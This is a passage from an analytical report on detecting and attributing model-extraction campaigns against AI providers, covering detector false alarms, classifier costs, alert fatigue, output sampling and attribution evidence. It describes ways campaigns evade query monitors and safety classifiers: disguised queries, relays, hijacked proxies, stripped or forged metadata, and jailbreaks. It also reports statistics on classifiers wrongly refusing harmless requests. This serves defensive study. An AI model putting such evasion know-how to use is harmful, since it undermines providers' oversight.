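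Legitimate groups of accounts that resemble a campaign are easy to find. For example, companies routinely compare models by giving them standard sets of exam questions. Khilar simulated customers who ran one such set, the school maths problems of GSM8K, from three or ten accounts. Khilar's two-scale test, which looks for groups of accounts that concentrate on a topic without repeating near-identical queries, raised alarms in 79 to 80 per cent of weeks with these benchmark runs, about as often as it did for extraction. The test was otherwise the best calibrated of the detectors, with false alarms in only 0.7 per cent of weeks.

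The two-scale test caught campaigns of questions written by people 94 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for machine-generated questions. Khilar had designed it expecting it to recognise the machine-generated questions typical of extraction. Benchmark runs on MMLU, an exam that covers dozens of subjects, set it off in 2 to 7 per cent of weeks. The test responds when several accounts move together to a topic that is unusual for the service, whatever their reason. An alarm is therefore a good reason to find out who the customers are, but not enough reason to ban them.

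### Small and disguised campaigns

Khilar's most robust detector, hollowed selection, considers only the direction in which each account deviates from normal traffic, not how far. An account that asks mostly about maths and one that asks about maths half of the time deviate in the same direction. Khilar fixed all the settings and then ran the detector once on 17 later weeks not used in the design. It caught every campaign of generated maths problems. It also caught 50 to 57 per cent of campaigns in which half the queries were ordinary, while the two-scale test caught none of these. Hollowed selection raised false alarms in 1.9 per cent of attack-free windows, about twice the intended rate.

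These results come from small populations in which at least one account in seven was hostile. When hostile accounts made up 2.5 per cent or less, Khilar found no detector that both kept to its false alarm rate and caught a useful share of campaigns. Detection is harder still for a large provider, since 50 hostile accounts among 100,000 customers make up only 0.05 per cent.

The two-scale test failed because it increasingly picked the wrong accounts to score as the population grew. Khilar assembled populations of up to 10,000 accounts and scored the hostile accounts as a group. The group was above the threshold at every population size, so the evidence was still there, but it is impossible to score every possible group of 50 among 10,000 accounts. An alternative method that examined up to 20 candidate groups found nearly all undisguised campaigns when thresholds were chosen in hindsight, but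 when they were set in advance, its false alarm rate never fell below 5 per cent.

Dividing customers into smaller windows helps a provider only if the division happens to keep the hostile accounts together, which raises the hostile share in some windows. When Khilar split a population into small windows with one hostile account in each, every detector failed in all 352 trials. The detection rates that Liu and colleagues report at a hostile share of 5 per cent therefore apply to a provider that already has a window with that much hostile traffic.

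The past traffic used to set the threshold may also contain the attack. Liu and colleagues tested this by mixing hostile queries into their reference data. With 1 per cent contamination, detection at a 5 per cent hostile share fell from 59.7 to 31.0 per cent. With 5 per cent contamination, it fell almost to zero, and the detector flagged 62.7 per cent of legitimate windows because clean traffic looked unusual compared with the contaminated data. In Khilar's experiments, hollowed selection's detection rate fell from 98 to 32 per cent when a campaign was already growing during the calibration weeks.

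Keeping a trusted older sample of traffic helps somewhat, but the sample becomes outdated as customers' interests change. In one of Khilar's tests, using an old sample raised detection of a slowly growing campaign from 12 to 44 per cent, but with a false alarm rate of 5.2 per cent.

Disguise can also reduce what the attacker gains. Liu and colleagues tried attack queries chosen to resemble normal traffic in a film-review task. At a 5 per cent hostile share, detection fell from 84 to 70 per cent, but the accuracy of the copied model also fell, from 76 to 67 per cent. In Khilar's maths experiments, 3,000 queries from an undisguised campaign improved a small model by 10.4 percentage points, while the best campaign that avoided every detector improved it by 4.4. However, the 4.4-point gain is about 18 problems out of 400, on a single model that could barely do the maths beforehand. Another small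 model, which already had most of the skill, gained as much from disguised campaigns as from open ones.

Attacks are also harder to disguise when it is hard to find questions that are both useful for training and typical of real users. A company that relays its own customers' requests to another company's model has an unlimited supply of such questions. Khilar cites a case reported by Anthropic in which a relay sent almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six per account per day. If a relay's traffic has the same distribution as real users' traffic, the α/π bound applies and no monitor of queries can separate the two. Khilar did not simulate a relay, so this remains a conjecture. An account that mixes requests from many customers might jump between subjects in a way that a single person's account does not.

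Some attackers do not try to hide. The largest campaign Anthropic has reported involved more than 151 million exchanges in three months through more than 3,500 accounts. That is several hundred exchanges per account per day, which a simple count would reveal.

Khilar is unusually open about the study's weaknesses, and published all 74 failures among the 184 predictions written down before the experiments. WildChat records consumer chat, not the automated requests that businesses send through an API. Those requests may be more coordinated, which would raise the barrier, but only providers have the logs needed to determine how coordinated their own customers are. A network address may not correspond to one person, because people can share an address or use several. The main experiments also left out accounts with fewer than ten queries a week, which a patient attacker might use. There were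 few test weeks, and a detector that raises no false alarms in 24 weeks could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 12 per cent.

### Proofs about defences that only observe queries

The α/π bound applies to campaigns whose queries have the same distribution as legitimate ones. Cryptographers have shown that detection can fail even when the distributions differ, because there may be no practical program that can find the difference.

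Canetti and Karchmer (2021), in *Covert Learning*, imagine a biologist who wants to learn how a molecule's structure affects its activity, in a laboratory where anyone can watch the experiments. They prove that for some problems she can choose experiments that are informative to her, while an onlooker who sees every experiment and result learns nothing beyond what randomly chosen examples would have taught. She has this advantage because only she knows the random numbers used to choose the experiments. They point out that a provider who monitors queries for signs of extraction is in the onlooker's position.

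The proofs cover two simple kinds of model. A parity function outputs whether the number of 1s in certain positions of a bit string is odd or even. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and the proof applies to trees whose size grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length (polynomial size). The proofs also assume a similar limit on the onlooker's computing time, because an onlooker with unlimited time could break the scheme.

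Both proofs rely on the unproven assumption that a problem called Learning Parity with Noise (LPN) is hard to solve. Someone picks a secret set of positions and publishes many random strings of bits, each labeled "odd" or "even" for the number of 1s in those positions. A small share of the labels are wrong. The task is to find the secret positions. School algebra would be enough if all the labels were correct, but nobody knows an efficient method when some are wrong. For parity functions, Canetti and Karchmer assume that the problem is hard even when errors are fairly rare. For decision trees, they assume that it is hard even for algorithms given far more than polynomial time, which is called sub-exponential hardness.

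Karchmer's *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023) studies observational defences, which try to detect extraction from the distribution of a client's queries. Such a defence is complete if legitimate clients can use the model freely, and sound if it stops hostile clients before they can copy the model. Karchmer proved that, if the sub-exponential learning parity with noise (LPN) assumption holds, no efficient observational defence for models that a polynomial-size decision tree can compute can be sound while meeting even a basic form of completeness.

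No efficient defence that relies only on queries can therefore come with a guarantee for every kind of model, since the guarantee would have to cover decision trees. The proofs do not establish that someone can copy a large language model unnoticed, because their covert queries look like random strings of bits. Such strings may be normal input for a simple classifier, but random text would be conspicuous in a chatbot's logs. The published theorems do not cover models that answer in ordinary language, or evidence other than queries.

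### Signals other than the queries

In September 2026 the US NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an advisory on extraction by six Chinese AI companies. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, it lists these signs of a campaign:

- continuous use, day and night, without the pauses and variation of human activity
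- an unusual ratio of subscription use to API use
- new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum usage
- coordinated behaviour across a pool of accounts
- sudden changes in the metadata that identifies an account

The advisory also recommends stronger customer identity checks and closer monitoring of individual subscriptions that carry as much traffic as a whole company. Most of these signs do not depend on what the customer asks, so they could expose a relay even if all its questions are genuine.

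Each sign also has innocent explanations. Continuous use is most suspicious on a subscription sold to one person, because people have to sleep, but that person may have left a coding agent running overnight. Companies that use a model through an API often run automated jobs around the clock. A company that has just bought many subscriptions may use them heavily from the first day. Help Net Security gives no false positive rate for any of the signs, so a provider would have to measure how often its legitimate customers show them, just as it would for a test based on queries.

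Attackers can also hide some of this evidence. The advisory describes operators who remove identifying information from their requests and use central systems to spread traffic across APIs, cloud platforms and other services. A provider may then see only part of a campaign, and that part may look like a small customer's traffic. The agencies therefore encourage companies to share indicators such as network addresses, query volumes and timing patterns.

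Account evidence is much more powerful when combined with queries. In one experiment, Khilar assumed that a provider had already identified 30 per cent of a campaign's 50 accounts, for example through payment details. Adding the 50 accounts whose queries deviated from normal traffic in the direction most similar to theirs raised the share of the campaign identified to between 96 and 100 per cent, in populations of 2,500 to 10,000 accounts. Hostile accounts made up at most 2 per cent of these populations, and no detector based on queries alone had been usable at that level.

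Knowing a few hostile accounts helps because the provider can look for others that behave similarly, rather than having to search for the right group. But Khilar's experiment gave the provider more information than it would have in practice, including the size of the campaign and thresholds chosen with hindsight. Also, if 15 accounts were known and all 50 additions were new, at least 15 of the additions must have been legitimate customers, because only 35 hostile accounts remained to be found. Someone would have to review the additions before closing any accounts.

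An attacker would have very little room to hide from a monitor that knew which accounts to watch. Khilar considered a campaign sending 1,640 queries a week for twelve weeks, and calculated how many extra maths questions it could send before an ideal monitor with that knowledge would be expected to detect it. About 1.5 per cent of ordinary users' queries were of this kind, so the campaign could send roughly 290 such questions without looking unusual, and only about 51 more before expected detection.

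Khilar also proposes that providers test for coordination by slowing down a suspicious group of accounts during randomly chosen weeks and watching whether other accounts take over the work. Choosing the weeks at random keeps changes in customers' interests from distorting the test. In simulations, the test detected every campaign that moved its work to accounts the provider had not yet flagged, but it also raised an alarm in 82 to 98 per cent of runs with a legitimate team that shared its work among accounts in the same way. The test took twelve weeks, during which any legitimate customers in the suspicious group would have had slower service.

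## The cost of reviewing alerts and outputs

When a detector flags a conversation or a group of accounts, someone has to decide whether it was an attack. On a busy service, this can take more hours than any organisation could staff, because attacks are rare and even an accurate detector wrongly flags some of the other traffic. But a deployer that suspects tampering with its system's answers may have no alerts to narrow down which answers to read.

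### From traffic to working hours

If a service handles N interactions a day and b is the base rate, a detector produces

true alerts = N × b × TPR

false alerts = N × (1 − b) × FPR

In an invented example, a provider handles 100 million interactions a day, of which 1,000 are hostile. Its detector catches 90 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of legitimate interactions. It therefore raises 900 true alerts and 99,999 false ones, so only about 0.9 per cent of alerts are real attacks. At three minutes per alert, reviewing one day's alerts takes about 5,045 hours, which is a full working day for some 630 people, or 5.6 hours for each attack detected.

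Catching more attacks would hardly change the review workload. A detector that caught all 1,000 attacks would raise about 101,000 alerts, about 100,000 of them false. Halving the false positive rate would nearly halve the hours spent on review. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 111,000 legitimate interactions.

Precision also improves if the provider concentrates on accounts where attacks are more common. If one interaction in 1,000 on those accounts is hostile, the same detector would have a precision of 47 per cent. OpenAI applies extra scrutiny to accounts it considers higher-risk when they use GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026. For these accounts, the model refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests, and the monitoring systems examine more context.

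Another option is to judge many queries together. With windows of 1,500 queries, the hypothetical service would have about 67,000 windows a day. At the 0.3 per cent false positive rate that Liu and colleagues measured, about 200 of them would raise false alarms. But a reviewer would have to search up to 1,500 queries for each alarm, and 1,000 attacks scattered across 100 million interactions would be far too sparse for such a test to detect.

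### Adding a second automatic stage

Suppose the provider adds a filter that examines only the detector's alerts. The filter passes 95 per cent of the true alerts and 1 per cent of the false ones to human reviewers.

| Per day, invented example | Detector alone | Detector and filter |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 900 | 855 |
| False alerts | 99,999 | 1,000 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 46% |
| Hours of review | 5,045 | 93 |
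| Attacks detected | 90% | 85.5% |
| Attacks missed | 100 | 145 |

The filter misses 45 attacks a day that the detector had caught, and it saves 4,952 hours of review, or 110 hours for each missed attack. If each missed attack could do great damage, the provider might prefer to pay for the hours, but it probably can't hire 630 reviewers. Without the filter, a team with 93 hours a day could read only 1,855 of the 100,900 alerts, so the detector's 90 per cent detection rate would mean little. If the team chose alerts at random, it would find about 17 attacks a day, compared with 855 with the filter.

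Limiting the filter to passing on 1 per cent of the false alerts is difficult. The only legitimate conversations it receives are those the detector has wrongly flagged, so it will probably do worse on them than on ordinary traffic, especially if the two programs were trained on similar examples. If it passed on 5 per cent of the false alerts, reviewers would have 5,855 alerts to read, which would take 293 hours, and precision would fall to 15 per cent.

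Losing 5 per cent of the true alerts is also more than many security teams would accept. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, reviewed 119 publications and put the usual limit for filters in production at under 2 per cent. The limit is low because suppressing a true alert can do far more harm than spending a few minutes on a false one. Ndichu and colleagues also warn that attackers who understand a filter can make an attack look harmless to it, and that few studies of working systems report any protection against this.

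The computing cost of a second stage depends mainly on how much traffic reaches it. If the detector costs c₁ per interaction, the filter costs c₂, and a share e of interactions goes on to the filter, the average cost per interaction is

c₁ + e × c₂

In the invented example, e is about 0.1 per cent, so a filter that cost 100 times as much per item as the detector would add only about 10 per cent to the cost of screening.

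### What safety classifiers cost in practice

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on the classifiers that stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. These classifiers block an exchange instead of sending it to a human reviewer, so a false positive leaves the user without an answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the original version added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model. It also raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the original version reduced the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86 to 4.4 per cent.

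Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set out to make the system harder to evade while using less compute. They first replaced the separate checks on prompts and answers with one classifier that reads both together, which was more robust but used 50 per cent more compute. They then added a smaller classifier that screened all traffic and escalated only suspicious exchanges to the larger one. Many false positives were acceptable at this first stage because the smaller classifier did not refuse anything itself.

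The formula above accounts well for the savings. The small classifier cost about a third as much as the main one and escalated about 10 per cent of traffic, so the average cost was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the cost of running the main classifier on everything. The small classifier made up 77 per cent of that average, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report.

Cunningham and colleagues then replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces while writing its answer. For one open model, they estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Because the probe adds almost no computation and escalated 5.5 per cent of traffic, average computation fell from 0.43 to about 0.055, roughly the eightfold reduction they measured.

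| System tested by Cunningham and colleagues | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Queries refused | Serious jailbreaks per million test attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, separate checks | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier for whole exchanges | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then main classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then main classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

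The jailbreak rates are based on only 13, 2, 5 and 1 discoveries, so the differences among the last three systems could be due to chance. The reduction in computing is much more certain. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1 per cent to the computing for Claude Opus 4.0. The same classifier would probably add a larger percentage to a model that needs less computing.

The improvement in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Anthropic describes the new rate of 0.05 per cent as an 87 per cent drop from the original 0.38 per cent. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the earlier design refused only 0.073 per cent of queries, which makes the drop about a third. Both intermediate designs refused fewer queries than the final one. The final design's 0.05 per cent includes any real attacks it refused, so the rate of false refusals can't be higher. On a service with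 100 million queries a day, that would still mean up to 50,000 false refusals daily.

Those refusals affect some users more than others. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A virologist might therefore be refused every week, while most people never are.

### Language models as reviewers

A language model can do some of the reading that a person would otherwise do. For ChatGPT Agent, launched in July 2025, OpenAI used a fast classifier to flag anything related to biology. A reasoning model then checked whether the flagged content was safe to show the user. The classifier found 96 per cent of biology-related content with a precision of 74 per cent. On difficult examples that biologists had labelled, the reasoning model caught 84 per cent of the dangerous content with a precision of 65 per cent. OpenAI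 says it chose to catch more dangerous content even though this sometimes blocks safe uses.

OpenAI tested the classifier on examples that represented real traffic, but the reasoning model's measured precision does not carry over to everyday use. The reasoning model's test examples were harder than most real conversations, which would make it look less precise than it is. However, dangerous content was probably also far more common in those examples, which would make it look more precise.

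For GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, OpenAI reports that the full monitoring system caught 94.8 per cent of high-risk biology cases and 80.6 per cent of high-risk cybersecurity cases in a deliberately difficult test. In cybersecurity, the check on prompts caught 74.9 per cent of cases and the check on the model's answers caught 79.8 per cent. If the two checks failed independently, together they would catch about 95 per cent. Assuming the overall 80.6 per cent counts cases caught by either check, they mostly missed the same cases. Adding a second layer of review helps much less when it misses the same cases as the first.

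A determined attacker will also look for the cases that monitors miss. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6's safeguards in several rounds and found jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks in each, often within hours. It had more information about the safeguards than a real attacker would have. OpenAI worked on fixes for the jailbreaks the institute showed it, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

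Training the model itself to refuse involves a similar trade-off. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra gave unsafe answers to 0.2 per cent of the most serious biology prompts, compared with 5.7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model of the previous generation. But wrongful refusals of harmless biology prompts rose from 1.1 to 2.2 per cent.

Language models that review alerts are also vulnerable to prompt injection, unlike older filters. Ndichu and colleagues recommend testing the models for resistance to these attacks before relying on them.

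### Alert fatigue

Most of the evidence on human reviewers comes from security operations centres, teams that watch an organisation's network for signs of intrusion. Their alerts concern suspicious logins and programs more often than conversations with an AI, but the work is similar. Ndichu and colleagues describe alert fatigue using three measures: the share of alerts that nobody investigates, the false positive rate, and the decline in an analyst's accuracy over a shift.

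In one large operation, reportedly only about 0.01 per cent of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. At three minutes per alert, an analyst would read 160 alerts in an eight-hour day and see a real one about once every 62 working days. Anyone would find it hard to stay attentive for that long. Analysts cope by suppressing whole categories of alert, skimming for those marked severe, or trusting the tool's own score, and each of these habits can let an attacker go unnoticed.

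Estimates of how many alerts go unread vary widely. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) reports an average of 28 per cent, from a survey of 250 security professionals by the vendor Prophet Security. Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise* reports 63 per cent, from a survey of 1,450 professionals by another vendor, Vectra AI. Both companies sell products meant to solve the problem, so the exact figures deserve some caution. In Prophet's survey, 60 per cent of respondents also recalled at least one uninvestigated alert that later became a serious incident. This figure does not show what share of ignored alerts turned out to be real.

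The volume of alerts differs just as much between organisations. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (SANS, 2026), sponsored by TandemTrace, describes a mid-sized organisation that receives 4,500 alerts a day. At ten minutes per alert, reviewing them all would require nearly 94 full-time analysts working without breaks. But *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports that the median organisation in Prophet's survey receives about 100 alerts a day, which would require about two analysts at the same pace.

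Many teams now use AI to help investigate alerts, and Kohgadai reports that 72 per cent of teams already doing so had cut investigation time by at least a quarter. Cutting a quarter of the 5,045 hours in the invented example would leave about 3,780, which is still far too many, so the larger gain has to come from sending people fewer alerts. Kohgadai also found that 46 per cent of teams that had built their own AI tools later scrapped or replaced them. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that, in a separate survey of 444 practitioners, 79 per cent used AI tools but only 36 per cent had made them part of a defined procedure. Crowley's main worry is that analysts will accept confidently worded, well-formatted output that they lack the expertise to challenge.

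Teams that can't read every alert can read the most suspicious ones first. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) used eight security datasets, most of them from test environments, to test a way of ranking alerts. An alert scored higher if it was severe, if its type was rare, if it did not recur at regular intervals, or if the same machine or user had recently set off many alerts or alerts of several kinds. On average, a true alert had a 92 per cent chance of ranking above a false one, compared with 72 per cent when alerts were ranked by severity alone.

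This is a substantial improvement, but it would not be enough on its own for a very large service. If the method worked equally well on the 99,999 false alerts in the invented example, about 8,000 of them would still rank above a given true alert on average, and reading those would take 400 hours. Some attacks would rank near the top and take much less time to find. But alerts from an attacker who used a new account for each attempt would probably rank low, because the method looks for several alerts connected to the same source.

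Grouping similar alerts can save more time, because an analyst can make one decision for the whole group. Ndichu and colleagues describe a system called DeepCASE that does this, and report that it cut analysts' workload by about 90 per cent in a test that included real company data. The saving depends on accurate grouping, since one wrong decision could dismiss every attack in a group.

### Reading outputs for signs of tampering

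A deployer may also need to know whether someone has altered its system's answers, for example by poisoning the documents it looks up or rewriting its system prompt. The simplest check is to read a random sample of outputs. If a fraction r of outputs is corrupted, the chance that a sample of n contains none is (1 − r)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one when r is small, n must be about ln(20)/r, or roughly 3/r. If one output in 10,000 is corrupted, someone has to read about 30,000 outputs, which takes 1,500 hours at three minutes each.

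OpenAI estimated that 99.9534 per cent of the outputs of its model GPT-5.4 Thinking would comply with its harassment policy, even without other safeguards. That leaves about one violation in 2,100 outputs, so a reviewer would need to read roughly 6,400 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. These violations are ordinary model failures, but the same arithmetic applies to finding equally rare outputs caused by tampering.

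Ordinary failures also make tampering harder to recognise. If 1 per cent of a system's answers contain an innocent mistake and one in 10,000 is corrupted, a sample of 30,000 will include about 300 innocent mistakes and three corrupted answers. The reviewer has to notice that those three have something in common, such as a link to the same website. Finding no corrupted answers is not very reassuring either. If a random sample of 30,000 contains none, the deployer can be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below one in 10,000, but on a service with 100 million outputs a day, that could still mean thousands of corrupted answers.

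Targeted sampling works much better when the deployer can guess what an attacker would change. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a customer-service phone number, and scammers have replaced a tenth of these numbers. The overall corruption rate is one in 10,000, so a random sample would need 30,000 answers to be likely to catch a corrupted one. A sample of only answers with a phone number would need about 30. Better still, a program could check every phone number against the company's official list without anyone having to read the answers.

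A deployer that checks only the details it expects attackers to change can miss other tampering. If it checks only phone numbers, for example, it won't notice that someone has changed its refund policy. It therefore makes sense to spend most of the effort on links, payment details and other likely targets, and to check a small random sample of outputs for unexpected changes. The deployer can also ask a fixed set of questions with known answers every day and have a program look for changes. This takes little effort, but it misses tampering that affects only certain users or topics.

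Random sampling is even less practical for finding the attacks that a detector misses. In the invented example, the detector misses 100 attacks among nearly 100 million unflagged interactions, so someone would have to read about three million interactions to have a good chance of finding a missed attack. A provider can learn more by planting known attacks in the traffic and counting how many its detector and reviewers catch, though the result applies only to attacks like those planted.

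Some tampering is too subtle for any reader to notice, however large the sample. A summary may leave out one important clause, or a program may contain a security flaw that looks like an ordinary line of code. If reviewers recognise only a fraction d of the corrupted outputs, the required sample grows to 3/(r × d). For example, if one output in 10,000 is corrupted and reviewers recognise one corrupted output in five, they need to read 150,000 outputs.

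Running the system again with and without a suspect document can sometimes reveal a change that looks reasonable on its own, such as a CV score raised from 6 to 7. Detecting a small bias across many answers requires a large sample. If tampering raised the share of answers that recommend a certain product from 50 to 52 per cent, a deployer would need about 9,800 answers from before the tampering and as many from after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the shift with a standard statistical test.

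### The privacy of people who did nothing wrong

Each false alert that reaches a human reviewer exposes an innocent person's conversation. In the invented example, reviewers who relied on the detector alone would read 111 innocent conversations for every attack they found, but with the filter they would read slightly more than one. Random sampling is the most intrusive method in this respect, because nearly every sampled conversation belongs to someone who did nothing wrong. People tell chatbots about their health, work and relationships, and may well object more to a stranger reading these conversations than to a program scanning them.

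Automatic review before human review protects privacy and saves time. With GPT-5.6, accounts that reach a certain level of risk may first go through a deeper automated review, and OpenAI says manual review follows only in certain cases. For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI used experts on biological threats for some of the manual review. Such experts are harder to find than general reviewers, which is another reason to send them few cases.

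A provider can also study usage without anyone reading individual conversations. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details, a program groups similar summaries, and staff see only descriptions of groups that include enough different users. This could reveal a new kind of misuse that no detector was designed to find, but it is poorly suited to rare attacks. The 1,000 hostile interactions in the invented example are 0.001 per cent of a day's traffic, and unless they closely resembled each other, they would probably go unnoticed within larger groups. If a suspicious group did appear, someone would still have to read conversations to find out who was responsible.

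### Who pays

The provider pays for classifiers and reviewers, and presumably recovers at least some of the cost through its prices. Users are inconvenienced when a classifier refuses a legitimate request. OpenAI places fewer restrictions on qualified biologists and security researchers, but they have to apply and have their identity or institution checked, so they take on paperwork to avoid some false positives. The victims of missed attacks are often outsiders, such as the banks in the Latin American campaign. A provider that pays for review but bears only part of the damage from missed attacks has a reason to review less than would be best for everyone.

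A provider's classifiers help deployers, but they mainly detect content the provider wants to block, such as help with weapons. They can't detect an incorrect refund policy, so the deployer has to check for that itself. Small deployers are at a disadvantage because much of the cost of checking doesn't fall with lower traffic.

Suppose a small company's chatbot handles 2,000 interactions a day, with the same base rate and detector as the large provider in the invented example. It would get about two false alerts a day and a real one roughly every eight weeks. Reading the false alerts would take only six minutes a day, but the company would first need a detector, usable logs and someone who can recognise an attack. That person would see more than a hundred false alerts for every real one and might reasonably stop checking them.

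Checking the chatbot's outputs would be even less realistic. The required sample depends on the corruption rate, not the size of the service, so the company would still have to read about 30,000 outputs to find corruption that affects one in 10,000. Its chatbot takes 15 days to produce that many, and reading them would take one person about nine months. A company whose service produces 100 million outputs a day could review the same number for a tiny fraction of its revenue.

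Many small deployers therefore probably review nothing and wait for complaints. Even established security teams rely on reports from users. In Crowley's survey, 77 per cent of practitioners said that such reports trigger a response. But a user who receives a plausible false answer has no reason to complain.

Small deployers can make it easier for their model provider to respond to attacks it detects. Companies that use OpenAI's models through its API can include an identifier for each end user in their requests. If one user attacks the model, OpenAI can restrict that user alone. Without the identifier, OpenAI may be able to trace the attack only to the company's account, and any restriction could affect all of the company's customers.

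## Attributing an attack to an operator

A provider can close the accounts involved in a confirmed attack without knowing who was using them, but it needs to identify the operator to sue, ask a government to act, or keep the same people from coming back. A public accusation can contain three separate claims: that certain accounts act together, that a particular organisation runs them, and that a state knew about the campaign or directed it. Each claim needs its own evidence. If 500 accounts are paid for with the same card, they are almost certainly linked, but the card may belong to a reseller with thousands of unrelated customers. Even proof that a company's staff ran the accounts would not show that their government knew about the campaign.

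Most of the public evidence concerns model extraction. Between February and September 2026, Anthropic and three US agencies named eight Chinese companies.

### Clues and how they mislead

A network address identifies the connection that a request came from. Many accounts on one address may have a common operator, and an address registered to a company points to that company. But a university can put thousands of people behind one address, and attackers can use other people's connections. Bloomberg Law's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026) reports that Chinese state-sponsored hackers route their traffic through hijacked home and office devices. One such network, Raptor Train, infected more than 200,000 devices. Commercial services also rent out household connections, and Anthropic found that Alibaba had used some of these. When an attacker rents a connection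 this way, the address belongs to a household with no part in the campaign.

Shared payment details are good evidence that accounts are linked, because strangers rarely use the same card. An operator can hide the link by using a different virtual card number for each account. A stolen card identifies its owner rather than the operator, and a reseller's card identifies only the reseller.

Request metadata is the information sent with a request besides its text, such as identifiers added by the sender's software. It can be specific enough to identify a person, but the sender's software writes much of it, so an operator can remove or forge that part. For example, a company could insert the name of a rival's engineer to incriminate the rival. Nobody has shown that this happened in any of the extraction campaigns.

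The same program probably controls accounts that start, stop and change subject together. That program may belong to a reseller that spreads its customers' requests across many accounts to keep its service running. Synchronised traffic is therefore better evidence of who controls the accounts than of who wrote the requests.

A campaign that ends shortly before a company releases a new model may have supplied training data for it, but such timing is also common by chance. Suppose six companies each release a model every 60 days, at unrelated times. A campaign that ends on a random day has a 23 per cent chance of ending within the 14 days before a given company's next release, and an 80 per cent chance of ending that soon before a release by at least one of the six. Release dates can support an existing suspicion about one company, but they are a poor way to choose a suspect.

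A second provider's confirmation is most valuable if that provider reached its conclusion from its own records before hearing the first provider's conclusion. Two providers that see traffic from the same reseller can make the same mistake about who the reseller's customers are.

Investigators also used to treat an attacker's skill as a clue to their identity, since few groups outside governments could attack many organisations at once. Anthropic says skill is no longer a reliable signal. In its September cases, a political activist with stolen API keys, several criminals and a state spy all ran campaigns that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier.

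### The February accusations

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It expressed "high confidence" in each attribution, citing network addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000.

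Of the three campaigns, Anthropic gives the most detailed evidence for DeepSeek's, which was the smallest. Identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing linked the accounts. The operators had Claude grade answers against set criteria, which is useful for training a model, and write harmless alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Any company that offers a chatbot in China has to deal with censorship, so other companies would have reason to make the same political requests. The attribution to DeepSeek depends on metadata that Anthropic says it traced to specific researchers there. Those researchers could have acted without their employer's knowledge, but the shared payments and the traffic spread across many accounts make a private project less likely.

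Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made its campaign harder to recognise. Anthropic attributed the campaign to Moonshot through metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff there. Such a match points to specific people, but someone else could copy details from a public profile.

Anthropic attributed a campaign to MiniMax based on metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's public product plans. It detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model. Anthropic doesn't say whether it had already identified MiniMax internally by then. If it had, the release was a real test of its conclusion. Anthropic also found that the operators moved nearly half their traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its launch. This suggests central control, but legitimate customers also switch quickly to new models.

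Anthropic wrote that it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but it only described the evidence. It released no network addresses, account identifiers or metadata samples, and it didn't say how many of the 24,000 accounts belonged to each campaign. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed extraction with unrelated customers' requests. If those accounts are among the 24,000, many of the people who used them may have had no connection to the three companies. Outsiders have to take the attributions largely on trust, though Anthropic has a good reason for some of this secrecy, because operators who knew which metadata had exposed them would remove it.

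In the same month, Google Threat Intelligence Group published its account of the 100,000-prompt campaign against Gemini without naming an operator. The group gave the number of prompts, one of the instructions, the apparent purpose and the outcome. These details support the claim that the prompts belonged to one campaign. The group also said that extraction attempts came from companies and researchers around the world, and that it had seen no direct attacks on frontier models by the state-backed hacking groups it tracks.

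Google's suspects are spread worldwide while Anthropic's are Chinese, and Anthropic's rules may partly explain the difference. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so any use by a Chinese laboratory violates its rules. An American or European competitor could try to copy Claude through an ordinary paid account and attract much less attention.

### Resellers, stolen keys and relayed requests

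Developers in mainland China can't officially buy access to the leading American models, so many buy it through proxy resellers, known as transfer stations. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* summarises an investigation by the think tank ChinaTalk, which found Claude on sale for as little as 10 per cent of the usual price. Account farms open accounts in bulk, other businesses supply phone numbers and false identities, and a proxy server forwards each request through one of the accounts. The low prices come from free credits, shared subscriptions and, in some cases, stolen cards. Much of this description is based on interviews and circumstantial evidence.

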